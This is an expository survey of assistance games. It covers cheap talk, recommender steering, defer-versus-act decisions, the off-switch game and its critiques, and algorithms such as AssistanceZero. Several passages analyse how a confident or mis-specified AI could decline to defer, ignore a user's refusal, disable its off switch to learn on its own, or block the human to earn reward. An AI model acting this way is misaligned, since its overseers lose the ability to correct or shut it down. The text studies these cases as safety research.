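So far every lie has helped the robot to do what it was trying to do. That changes when the two players have different aims. Suppose a clinic uses a program to set doses of a painkiller. A patient's pain $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only she can feel it. The program wants the dose $a$ to equal $t$, while she wants a little more, $t + b$. Each loses the square of the distance from their ideal:

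$$u_R = -(a - t)^2, \qquad u_S = -(a - t - b)^2$$

If the program took every report at face value, a patient with pain $t$ would report $t + b$. A program designed to correct for this would subtract $b$, the patient would then report $t + 2b$, and so on. No equilibrium exists in which the patient's report reveals her exact pain.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed what happens instead. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. In their uniform example, which the clinic follows, the receiver answers with the midpoint of that interval. A patient exactly on the boundary $t_i$ between two intervals must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so her ideal dose lies halfway between them:

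$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1} + t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i + t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b,$$

which means that each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. Adding up $N$ such intervals shows that they fit between 0 and 1 only if $2bN(N-1) < 1$.

With $b = 0.05$, there can be at most three intervals. Patients can credibly report mild pain (up to 0.13), moderate pain (0.13 to 0.47) or severe pain (above 0.47), and the program responds with doses of 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. The top interval is the widest because every patient has a reason to exaggerate. A patient with pain of 0.40 still reports moderate pain, since her ideal dose of 0.45 is closer to 0.30 than to 0.73.

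A larger difference in aims leaves room for fewer intervals, as the formula shows:

| Difference $b$ | Most intervals possible | Typical error in the dose (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

In the last row the program gets no information and gives everyone 0.5. This uninformative equilibrium also exists at every smaller $b$, along with equilibria for every other number of intervals up to the maximum for that $b$. Crawford and Sobel prove, under further assumptions, that before the sender learns her type both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver does better in it as their preferences become more similar. Their theorem that these equilibria exist is correct, but the original proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected.

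The patient's incentive to exaggerate leaves her worse off too. With three intervals and $b = 0.05$, her average loss is 0.0184. If she could commit to reporting her exact pain, the dose would always be 0.05 below her ideal and she would lose only 0.0025. She can't credibly promise this, because once she feels the pain she would want to exaggerate it slightly.

An assistance game assumes that the robot and the user have the same interests, so $b$ is 0. A company that sells an assistant may have slightly different aims from its users, for example if it earns more when they spend longer with it. On this theory, even a small difference would give users who knew about it a reason to make their answers vaguer or to slant them.

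### When lying costs something

In Spence's model of education, unlike Crawford and Sobel's model, sending a message takes effort, and that effort makes the message believable. Suppose employers pay 2 more to applicants with a degree, and the effort of earning one is equivalent to losing 1 for an able applicant and 3 for a less able one. Only the able applicant gains from earning the degree, so it separates the two types. It wouldn't do so if the effort were the same for both.

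A cost of lying can have a similar effect. Let the patient's report be $r$, and suppose that exaggerating costs her $k(r-t)^2$, perhaps because she has to keep up the act during an examination. The scale has no upper end. If the program subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from every report, she chooses $r$ to minimise

$$(r - c - t - b)^2 + k(r - t)^2.$$

The patient's best exaggeration is $r - t = (b + c)/(1 + k)$. In equilibrium the program subtracts exactly what she adds, so $c = b/k$. With $b = 0.05$ and $k = 0.5$, every patient adds 0.10 and the program subtracts 0.10, so every dose matches the patient's pain even though every report is false. Exaggerating adds 0.005 to the patient's loss, bringing the total to 0.0075, well below the 0.0184 she loses when exaggeration carries no penalty.

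This works less well as $k$ shrinks, because the exaggeration $b/k$ grows without limit while a real scale has a limited range. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied senders who can use both messages with a penalty for misreporting and messages without one. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the model approaches Crawford and Sobel's. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most earlier theory dealt only with the extremes, in which people either could withhold verifiable information but not lie about it, or could say anything without penalty.

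### Users who steer their recommenders

Music and video services learn what people like from what they play, skip and rate. Developers usually assume that a person's reaction to an item depends on the item and not on the algorithm that picked it. In the terms used so far, a service built on this assumption treats its users as literal humans. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) argue in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that the assumption rarely holds. Many users know that their clicks will shape what they see next, which gives them a reason to click differently.

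Strategic signalling doesn't require a conflict of interest. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) gives the user and the platform the same utility function. The platform commits to a rule for turning viewing histories into recommendations. The user then goes through a trial period, in which she sees random clips and decides which to watch, and afterwards gets the recommendations the rule prescribes. A naive platform chooses its rule assuming that people in the trial period simply watch what they like.

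Their main example has a majority, a minority and three kinds of clip. Suppose a minority user likes 90% of mainstream clips, 90% of niche clips and none of the clips made for the majority. A clip she likes is worth 1 to her, one she dislikes is worth −1, and later recommendations count for twice as much as the trial. Someone who accepted every clip in the trial would watch one on average. The platform recommends niche clips to anyone who has watched a niche clip or has watched no mainstream or majority clips, and majority clips to everyone else.

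If she watches the mainstream clips she likes, she gains 0.30 from them on average. But there is a 19% chance that she will watch at least one mainstream clip and no niche clip. The platform will then take her for a majority user, and she will lose recommendations worth 1.8. The expected loss of about 0.35 exceeds the gain of 0.30, so she should skip mainstream clips that she would enjoy. These figures apply the rules of the example to a user who likes 90% of clips. She is in the same position as the type B cook, who hides a taste for butter because most people who share it want a different dinner.

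In this example, Haupt and colleagues also have minority users watch niche clips they don't like. Under the rule above, this would gain them nothing, since a user who skips everything else gets niche content anyway. Their more general result, which is sounder, is that at least some users will not simply watch what they like if users care enough about later recommendations and their tastes meet certain conditions.

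Minority users who avoid mainstream clips also make things worse for one another. If they all do it, the platform learns that people who watch those clips belong to the majority, which gives the next minority user even more reason to avoid them. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two groups, each user would be at least as well off if the other members of her group stopped distorting their choices.

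A platform that anticipated this steering could do at least as well for its users as a naive one, because it could always commit to the naive rule. But finding a better rule requires knowing users' true tastes, and most of the platform's data come from people who are already steering. Haupt and colleagues therefore suggest changes that require less knowledge. The platform could promise to ignore mainstream viewing when recommending, show more revealing clips in the trial period, or assume that minorities are somewhat larger than they appear in the data. Buttons such as "show me less of this" also help, because a user can press them without giving up a clip she wants to watch.

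Haupt and colleagues also surveyed TikTok users online. Nearly 60% said they actively curated their feeds. Some watched videos to the end just because they wanted more from the same category, and others hid an interest, such as hiking, from the app.

Surveys record only what people say they do, so Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment, reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were told neither. Independently, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's tastes. The songs were random for everyone,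 so only the instructions could produce differences between groups.

Participants told about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. Expecting recommendations raised the number of songs rated more among people who used music services more than once a week (by 4.7) than among the others (by 1.5), which would make sense if frequent users care more about good recommendations.

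Participants might have rated more songs only because the instructions drew attention to ratings. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time rated 3.0 fewer songs than the uninformed group, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. This is good evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. But if people were adapting to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should have had the largest effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. People may try to give a program the kind of signal it uses even when they gain nothing by doing so.

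The experiment also measured how often people sent signals, but could not measure whether the signals were true. Evidence of false signals comes from the survey afterwards. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar music. Others ignored songs they liked so that the service wouldn't flood them with more. About 47% of the answers described some deliberate steering on real platforms, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

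Even honest users can mislead a robot if how often they send signals depends on the algorithm. Suppose a listener presses "like" for 40% of the songs she enjoys under an old algorithm and 75% under a new one, and never for songs she doesn't enjoy. If she enjoys half of all songs, the chance that she enjoyed a song without a "like" is 38% under the old algorithm and 20% under the new one. A robot that learned her habits under the old algorithm would overestimate this chance under the new one.

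Cen and colleagues point out that this can also mislead a company when it tests its own products. If people press "like" more often after a change to the algorithm, the company will probably conclude that they prefer the new recommendations. But people may like the new recommendations less and be pressing the button to get different ones.

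## Choosing between acting, recommending and deferring

The buttery recipe had even odds of a gain of 2 or a loss of 4, for an expected change of −1, so a robot that could only make it or not make it kept to the usual dish. If the robot can also propose the recipe and let the cook refuse, only a cook who prefers rich food will accept, and the expected change from proposing it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = +1. The robot should therefore propose the recipe, even though it shouldn't make it without asking.

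Benavoli and colleagues give the robot three options after it has learned from the principal's comparisons. It can carry out the new action $x$ immediately, do nothing so that she keeps the status quo $o$, or defer by proposing $x$ and letting her accept or refuse.

### What a proposal is worth

Only differences in utility matter here, so let doing nothing have utility 0, and suppose the robot knows this. Suppose also that its posterior for the utility $U$ of the new action is normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. By the posterior-mean rule, acting then has expected utility $m$.

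The value of deferring depends on how well the principal decides. Under the Gaussian noise model with standard deviation $\sigma$, she accepts with probability $\Phi(U/\sqrt{2}\sigma)$. Averaging over the robot's belief gives

$$V_{\text{defer}} = m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{q}\right) + \frac{s^2}{q}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{q}\right), \qquad q = \sqrt{s^2 + 2\sigma^2},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. This is a special case of the formula of Benavoli and colleagues, which also allows the robot to be unsure about the status quo.

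$\Phi(m/q)$ is the overall chance that she accepts. The first term is the pair's expected utility if she accepted that often at random. The second is the gain from her tendency to accept when $x$ is good and refuse when it is bad. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty $s$ and shrinks as her errors get larger.

With $m = 0.2$, the options compare as follows:

| Robot's uncertainty $s$ | Human noise $\sigma$ | Chance she accepts | Acting | Deferring |
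|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 58% | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 56% | 0.20 | 0.11 |

In the last row, the robot believes the new action has only a 2% chance of being worse than the status quo. A noisy principal would still refuse it 44% of the time, nearly always by mistake, so the robot should act without asking.

The amount of noise that makes acting better depends heavily on $s$. The principal's $\sigma$ has to exceed about 2.8 when $s = 1$, but only about 0.03 when $s = 0.1$.

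Deferring can also beat doing nothing when the robot expects the new action to be slightly bad. With $m = -0.2$ and $s = \sigma = 1$, a proposal is still worth 0.14.

### Four cases

If the principal makes no errors, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, whatever shape the robot's belief has. She accepts when $U$ is positive and refuses when it is negative, so the pair receives $\max(U, 0)$. For every possible $U$, this is at least $U$ and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least the average of $U$, which is what acting earns, and at least 0, which is what doing nothing earns:

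$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

Benavoli and colleagues derive this from Jensen's inequality for convex functions, which also covers an uncertain status quo. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative. Its gain over acting is the average loss that her refusals prevent, which is 0.31 in the first row of the table.

Their full proposition has four cases:

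| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **She never errs** | Deferring ties with the better of acting and doing nothing | Deferring is always optimal |
| **She sometimes errs** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its value is at least that of both alternatives |

The lower left case follows because a robot that is certain of the principal's utility already knows which option is better, and a noisy principal will sometimes pick the other one. (If the two options are exactly equal, all three choices tie.) Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot with an error-prone principal will accept her supervision only if it is uncertain about her utility. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, as the example with $s = 0.1$ shows. They add that the result depends on whether the robot's belief is a single point, even if that point is incorrect, so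 a robot that is certain and wrong will also refuse to defer.

They reach the same conclusion for a different kind of error, in which the principal never picks the worse option but says she can't tell the two apart when their utilities differ by less than $\sigma$.

In these papers, "avoiding supervision" covers any case in which deferring isn't optimal. That includes a robot that quietly keeps to the usual risotto because it expects the new one to be bad, although nobody would call that a loss of control.

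### What a question costs

A principal who has to approve every dish may come to dislike the app. Suppose that answering a proposal lowers her utility by $c$. The robot should then defer only if deferring gains at least $c$ over the better alternative. In the first two rows of the table the gain is 0.31 and 0.14, so the robot should ask an errorless principal if $c$ is below 0.31, and a noisy one only if $c$ is below 0.14.

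A much smaller penalty for asking is enough to stop a confident robot from asking. With $s = 0.1$ and an errorless principal, deferring gains only 0.0008 over acting, so a penalty of 0.001 stops it. If asking carries any penalty at all, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even when the principal never errs. The effort she put into earlier comparisons doesn't affect this decision, because she has already spent it.

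Benavoli and colleagues penalize messages in proportion to their length and set the rate as a fraction $\gamma$ of $|\nu(o)|$, the size of the status quo's utility. This ties the penalty to the scale of the utilities, but also to their zero point, which is arbitrary. Under their formula, a question carries no penalty if the status quo has utility 0, but a large one if we then add 10 to every utility, even though this doesn't change the principal's preferences. A fixed penalty $c$ doesn't depend on the zero point.

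One proposal is that a principal who values her supervision should not penalise messages to the robot. This makes sense if she wants control for its own sake or doubts the robot's posterior. But if the interruptions bother her, a robot that ignores this will ask more often than is good for her by her own standards.

### Choosing what to propose

So far the new action was given, but a recipe app has to pick one from many candidates. Benavoli and colleagues compare three rules, each of which selects the $x$ with the highest expected score:

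- The *natural* rule scores $x$ by $\max(\nu(x), \nu(o))$, the utility she would get if she then chose without error.
- The *corporate* rule gives $x$ a score of 1 if she would accept it and 0 if she wouldn't.
- The *collaborative* rule scores $x$ by the utility she gets after her own noisy choice, so its expected score is exactly the value of deferring.

The natural and corporate rules are standard in Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best input to an unknown function in few trials. Researchers in that field call them expected improvement and probability of improvement.

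The corporate rule rewards acceptance, however small the benefit. If the robot knows the principal's utility exactly and she never errs, the natural and collaborative rules both pick the best available action, while the corporate rule allows any action better than the status quo. A robot that follows it could offer a long series of tiny improvements. Benavoli and colleagues chose the name because this leads to many exchanges, which earn more for companies that charge for use. If she can err but the robot still knows her utility, all three rules pick the best action, because she is then more likely to accept a larger improvement.

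An uncertain robot can get a different answer from each rule. The following figures apply their formulas to three invented dishes, with $\sigma = 1$ and a usual dish worth 0:

| New dish | $m$ | $s$ | Natural | Corporate | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.75 | **0.70** | 0.53 |
| Larger change | 0.80 | 1 | **0.92** | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Experiment | 0 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.76** |

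The corporate rule picks the small change because it is the dish she is most likely to accept. The collaborative rule picks the experiment, which will probably be either much better or much worse than her usual dish. She is unlikely to misjudge such a large difference, but she would often refuse the small change by mistake.

These scores apply only to a robot that cannot act without asking. Making the larger change immediately is worth 0.80, more than proposing any of the three. A robot that can act, recommend or defer should compare the highest posterior mean with the highest collaborative score, rather than choose a dish first and then decide whether to ask.

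Benavoli and colleagues write that the natural and corporate rules are ideally the best. This is hard to reconcile with their proposition that only the corporate rule can lead to a suboptimal action. They also assume that the robot can search all the candidates perfectly, which they call unrealistic. In practice, an uncertain robot would need several rounds of proposals and new comparisons to find the best action, and it might do better to propose some dishes mainly to learn from them.

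### A thousand simulated principals

The formulas assume a robot that computes its posterior exactly, or at least replaces it with a good normal approximation. Benavoli and colleagues tested how much the method of computation matters. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process with a random length-scale and variance, and generated 30 noisy comparisons from it with $\sigma = 1$. The robot then learned from the comparisons and chose to act, do nothing or defer. They gave it four ways to learn:

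- The maximum a posteriori (MAP) method keeps only the single most probable utility function and discards the uncertainty.
- Laplace's approximation puts a normal distribution around that most probable function.
- Expectation propagation fits a normal distribution by matching means and variances.
- The skew Gaussian process keeps the posterior's lopsided shape and draws samples from it.

The MAP robot never deferred. The other three differed little in how often they chose each option, and Benavoli and colleagues judged the skew Gaussian process closest to the optimal decisions. They conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty.

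The MAP result follows from the proposition, so it isn't really an empirical finding. A robot that keeps only the estimate $m = 0.2$ and is given $\sigma = 1$ calculates that deferring is worth 0.11 and acting 0.20, so it acts. If its uncertainty should have been $s = 1$, it loses 0.14 by acting instead of deferring. The simulation results give counts of decisions but not the utility the robots earned, so they don't show how large such losses usually are.

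The February version of the work warned against models "such as a neural network" that give no measure of uncertainty, and the results chart labels the MAP robot "NN". The December version adds that "deterministic" refers specifically to point predictions, so the argument applies to any method that outputs only one number per option. A neural network that outputs a distribution, or a group of networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty, can have a reason to defer.

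### The off-switch game

The three options come from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which studies when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

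Acting without asking represents disabling the off switch, and the robot has no reason to do that if the human never makes mistakes. If she presses the switch, the plan was bad for her, so a robot designed to serve her interests does better by stopping, even if it was almost sure the plan was good.

The reasoning requires that her decision depend on her utility. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would earn some average of $m$ and 0, which can't exceed the better of the two. For a robot with a normal belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the incentive to defer as

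$$\Delta = s^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |m| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her interventions, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were unrelated to her utility. With $m = 0.2$ and $s = \sigma = 1$, the two terms are 0.23 and 0.09, so the robot should defer. If $s$ is 0.1 instead, they are 0.003 and 0.089, and the robot should not defer.

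Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool as an example of a robot that should not defer. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

In simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified led it to defer but made it less useful, because a robot that is too uncertain can't tell which action is worth recommending. Average utility was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and the loss from exaggerating that uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

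*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any beliefs and any kind of human error, and proved that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version treats an irrational human as minimising her own utility, and that its robot never learns what she prefers. They therefore rebuilt the game around comparisons and a learned posterior.

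### Objections to the guarantee

Russell considered the off-switch result an important step towards provably beneficial machines. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the proof relies on assumptions that real machines and people may not satisfy.

His simplest example is an assistant, Rob, that can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right. Now suppose that with probability $\epsilon$ Rob receives the opposite of the right answer, whatever the stakes. Asking is then worth

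$$0.9(1-\epsilon) \cdot 45 + 0.1\,\epsilon \cdot (-5) = 40.5 - 41\epsilon,$$

so an error rate above about 1.2% makes it better to book without asking. A less confident Rob would tolerate far more. In another of Neth's examples the value is between −40 and 60, and the same calculation puts the threshold at about 31%.

The kind of error matters too. If Alice's mistakes followed the Gaussian noise model, they would mostly occur when the booking hardly mattered to her. Even the confident Rob should then ask her unless she was wrong more than about 8% of the time overall. But that model doesn't fit the errors Neth has in mind, which include a garbled "yes", lies, self-deception and strategic answers. These can occur even when a lot is at stake.

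Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that a robot may not defer to a noisy human, so Neth's example is consistent with their mathematics. Neth shows that a robot can fail to defer at any human error rate above zero if it is confident enough.

The example also shows that learning from Alice's answer is different from deferring to her. Suppose the error rate is 2% and Rob may listen to Alice and then decide for itself. After a "no", there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it has an expected value of about +2.8, so Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Rob has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, but she has no control over the outcome.

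Neth's other objection is that a robot might prefer not to learn. A theorem published by I. J. Good in 1967 shows that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to know, because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that allows for its own updating errors can sometimes rationally refuse free information. This objection is more speculative than the one Neth raises about errors, since it depends on what decision rules future machines follow. He notes that nothing in today's standard model architecture obviously corresponds to such a rule.

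One reply is that a robot shouldn't always defer to people who make mistakes, as the toddler example suggests. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises earlier work by Milli and others in which a robot that acts on a person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows orders literally. Neth agrees, provided the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. With a strange prior, Rob could ignore Alice for reasons that seem rational only given that prior.

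Neth argues that such failures matter even if they are rare, because one could be enough if the action can't be undone. He also argues that misleading signals are common. He borrows an example from Russell in which a machine stops climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would approve, it may not ask first.

Even an errorless human may not be enough when the robot knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

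| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should then refuse on version 1.0 and accept on 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth 7/4 on average. She can then infer from the question that the code is modern.

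If the assistant could tell her the type of code, she could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring can be optimal whenever the robot can communicate everything it has observed. Partial improvements can make the robot defer less, as happens in some of their games when the human learns more or the robot gains a few extra messages. They also point out that the original guarantee requires human feedback to carry no penalty, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022.

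In all of these results, whether the robot should defer depends on what it still has to learn from the human. If $m$ stays at 0.2 and $\sigma = 1$, the robot should stop asking once further evidence has reduced $s$ below about 0.59. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information. With $s = 1$, asking a noisy principal is worth 0.34, but learning her true utility in some other way would be worth 0.51. A robot that could learn it another way might disable its off switch, learn her utility, and then decide for itself.

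Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made this a general objection to Russell's approach, under the name "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour people prefer but certain that it should make paperclips. A robot can therefore be uncertain, as the theorem requires, and still have no reason to let anyone veto the most important part of its plan.

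Some researchers therefore make deference a separate requirement. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the robot five utilities in strict order of priority, with deference first and the task last. It proves that such a robot accepts correction in the one-round game of Garber and colleagues. Benavoli and colleagues likewise propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the robot's other tasks. A robot designed this way defers even when it has nothing left to learn, but it also loses the benefits of acting alone when the human is likely to be wrong. The self-driving car would obey the toddler unless its designer had also specified whose instructions to follow.

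## Computing good strategies for both players

Suppose a cook and her recipe app interact for ten turns, and she has four possible actions on each turn. The app could observe about a million different sequences of her actions, and a complete strategy has to cover all of them. Each player's best strategy also depends on the other's, so a solver can't work out one first and then the other.

In the most general version of this problem, several players share a reward but make different observations. Finding the best joint strategy is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. Much of the difficulty comes from private observations, because each player has to allow for everything the others might have seen. In an assistance game, the human and the robot both see the state and each other's actions, and the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues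 used this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker.

### One coordinator in place of two players

A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. Before each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists what to do under each possible $\theta$. The human then takes the action listed for her own $\theta$.

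The coordinator knows the rule, so it can use Bayes' theorem to infer what she probably wants from her action. In the app with three unlabelled buttons, 50% of cooks want the light recipe, 30% the medium one and 20% the rich one. If the rule is "press red for light, green for anything else" and she presses green, the probabilities become 60% for medium and 40% for rich.

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision-maker acts over time without seeing the whole state. The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for every pair of strategies in the game, the coordinator has a strategy that earns the same reward.

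Some optimal pair of strategies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. If two different sequences of actions lead to the same state and the same belief, the robot can treat them alike.

The reduction leaves one large obstacle. A rule for the human has an entry for every $\theta$, so on each turn the coordinator chooses among

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$$

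combinations of a rule and a robot action. With three buttons and three recipes there are $3^3 = 27$ rules. With ten of each there are ten billion, before counting the robot's actions. General POMDP algorithms cope badly with many actions, because the number of plans they have to consider compounds from turn to turn.

### Letting the human choose for herself

In 2018, Malik and colleagues removed the need to search over rules that assign the human an action for each $\theta$. They noticed that once the robot's plan is fixed, a human who knows $\theta$ can pick her best action, because what she would have done under a different $\theta$ no longer affects her payoff.

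Their method is a modified Bellman update, the step that computes the value of acting now from the values of the turns that follow. A plan $\sigma = (a^R, v)$ consists of the robot's action now and a continuation $v(a^H)$ for each thing the human might do. The algorithm starts at the last turn and works backwards:

1. Take one candidate plan for the robot.
2. For each $\theta$, calculate what each human action would be worth, given how the robot will continue after it:
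$$Q_H(s, a^H) = \sum_{s'} \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$
3. Keep the highest of these values, which gives the worth of the plan under that $\theta$:
$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q_H(s, a^H)$$
4. Discard plans that can't be the best under any belief, and move one turn back.
5. At the first turn, average each plan's values over the prior and choose the plan with the highest average.

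Here $s$ includes $\theta$, and $\alpha_\sigma$ is the list of the plan's values in every such state.

In the button game, suppose the plan is to make the light recipe after red and the medium one after green or blue. A cook who wants the light recipe gets 1 by pressing red, one who wants the medium recipe gets 1 by pressing green, and one who wants the rich recipe gets 0 whatever she presses. The plan's values are (1, 1, 0), with an average of 0.8. A plan with a different recipe for each button is better because its values are (1, 1, 1), with an average of 1. The search compares all the plans, so it also rejects the pooling equilibria that two independent players could get stuck in. With ten buttons and ten recipes, evaluating a plan takes 100 comparisons instead of a search through ten billion rules.

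Malik and colleagues proved that the modified update still finds an optimal strategy. They timed it on their cooking task with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The gain was about 3,500-fold with three recipes. The same change also improved approximate algorithms, one of which handled a version of the task with about $10^{10}$ states.

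The update can also allow for human error. In step 3, the algorithm then averages over the human's actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one given its value, instead of taking the maximum. This covers the Boltzmann human and many others. But the values of her actions still depend on the robot's plan, so even this noisy human has to anticipate how the robot will respond.

A second source of exponential growth remains, because a robot's plan needs a continuation for every human action. With ten buttons and ten recipes, there are ten billion ways to match recipes to buttons, and evaluating each one faster doesn't reduce that number. In the experiments, adding ingredients, which gives both players more actions, slowed the exact methods much more than adding recipes did. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac think planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone,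 so they looked for games that can be solved in one round.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a task far too large for any of these methods. A person builds a house in a Minecraft-like grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. There are over 20,000 possible actions and over $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if correct and loses 1 if wrong.

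They made the problem manageable by fixing a model of the human and looking only for the robot's best response to it, rather than for the best pair of strategies. This problem is also a POMDP, but only the robot makes choices in it.

They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a strategy by trial and error. An assistant trained with the basic version built none of the house on average. The shared reward depends partly on what the human does, so it is a noisy measure of the assistant's own actions, and even a sensible guess about an unknown house is often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the data is that touching blocks loses points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

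Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding an incentive to place correct ones raised its share of the house to 7%. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant would gain by preventing the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the human's next action and the type of block that belongs in each location.

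The search uses these predictions in place of the facts it can't observe. It picks a possible action for the assistant, draws a likely human action, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after both actions. If the network gives a probability $p$ that a stone block belongs in an empty location, placing one there has an expected reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. On that basis alone, the assistant should place the block only if $p$ is above 1/2. The network makes new predictions after each simulated human action, so the search can also account for what the assistant would learn by waiting.

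During training, the simulator has access to the blueprint, so it can correct the network's guesses. The network also needs a memory in place of an explicit belief, because without memory the assistant built essentially nothing.

With a human model based on imitation, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. After training, it did equally well without search, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play.

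### Choosing the simulated human

The assistant can be only as good as the human model it responds to, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared several. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them with a human assistant, and measured how well each model predicted those people's actions. The prediction error below is cross-entropy for people building alone, where lower is better:

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
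|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

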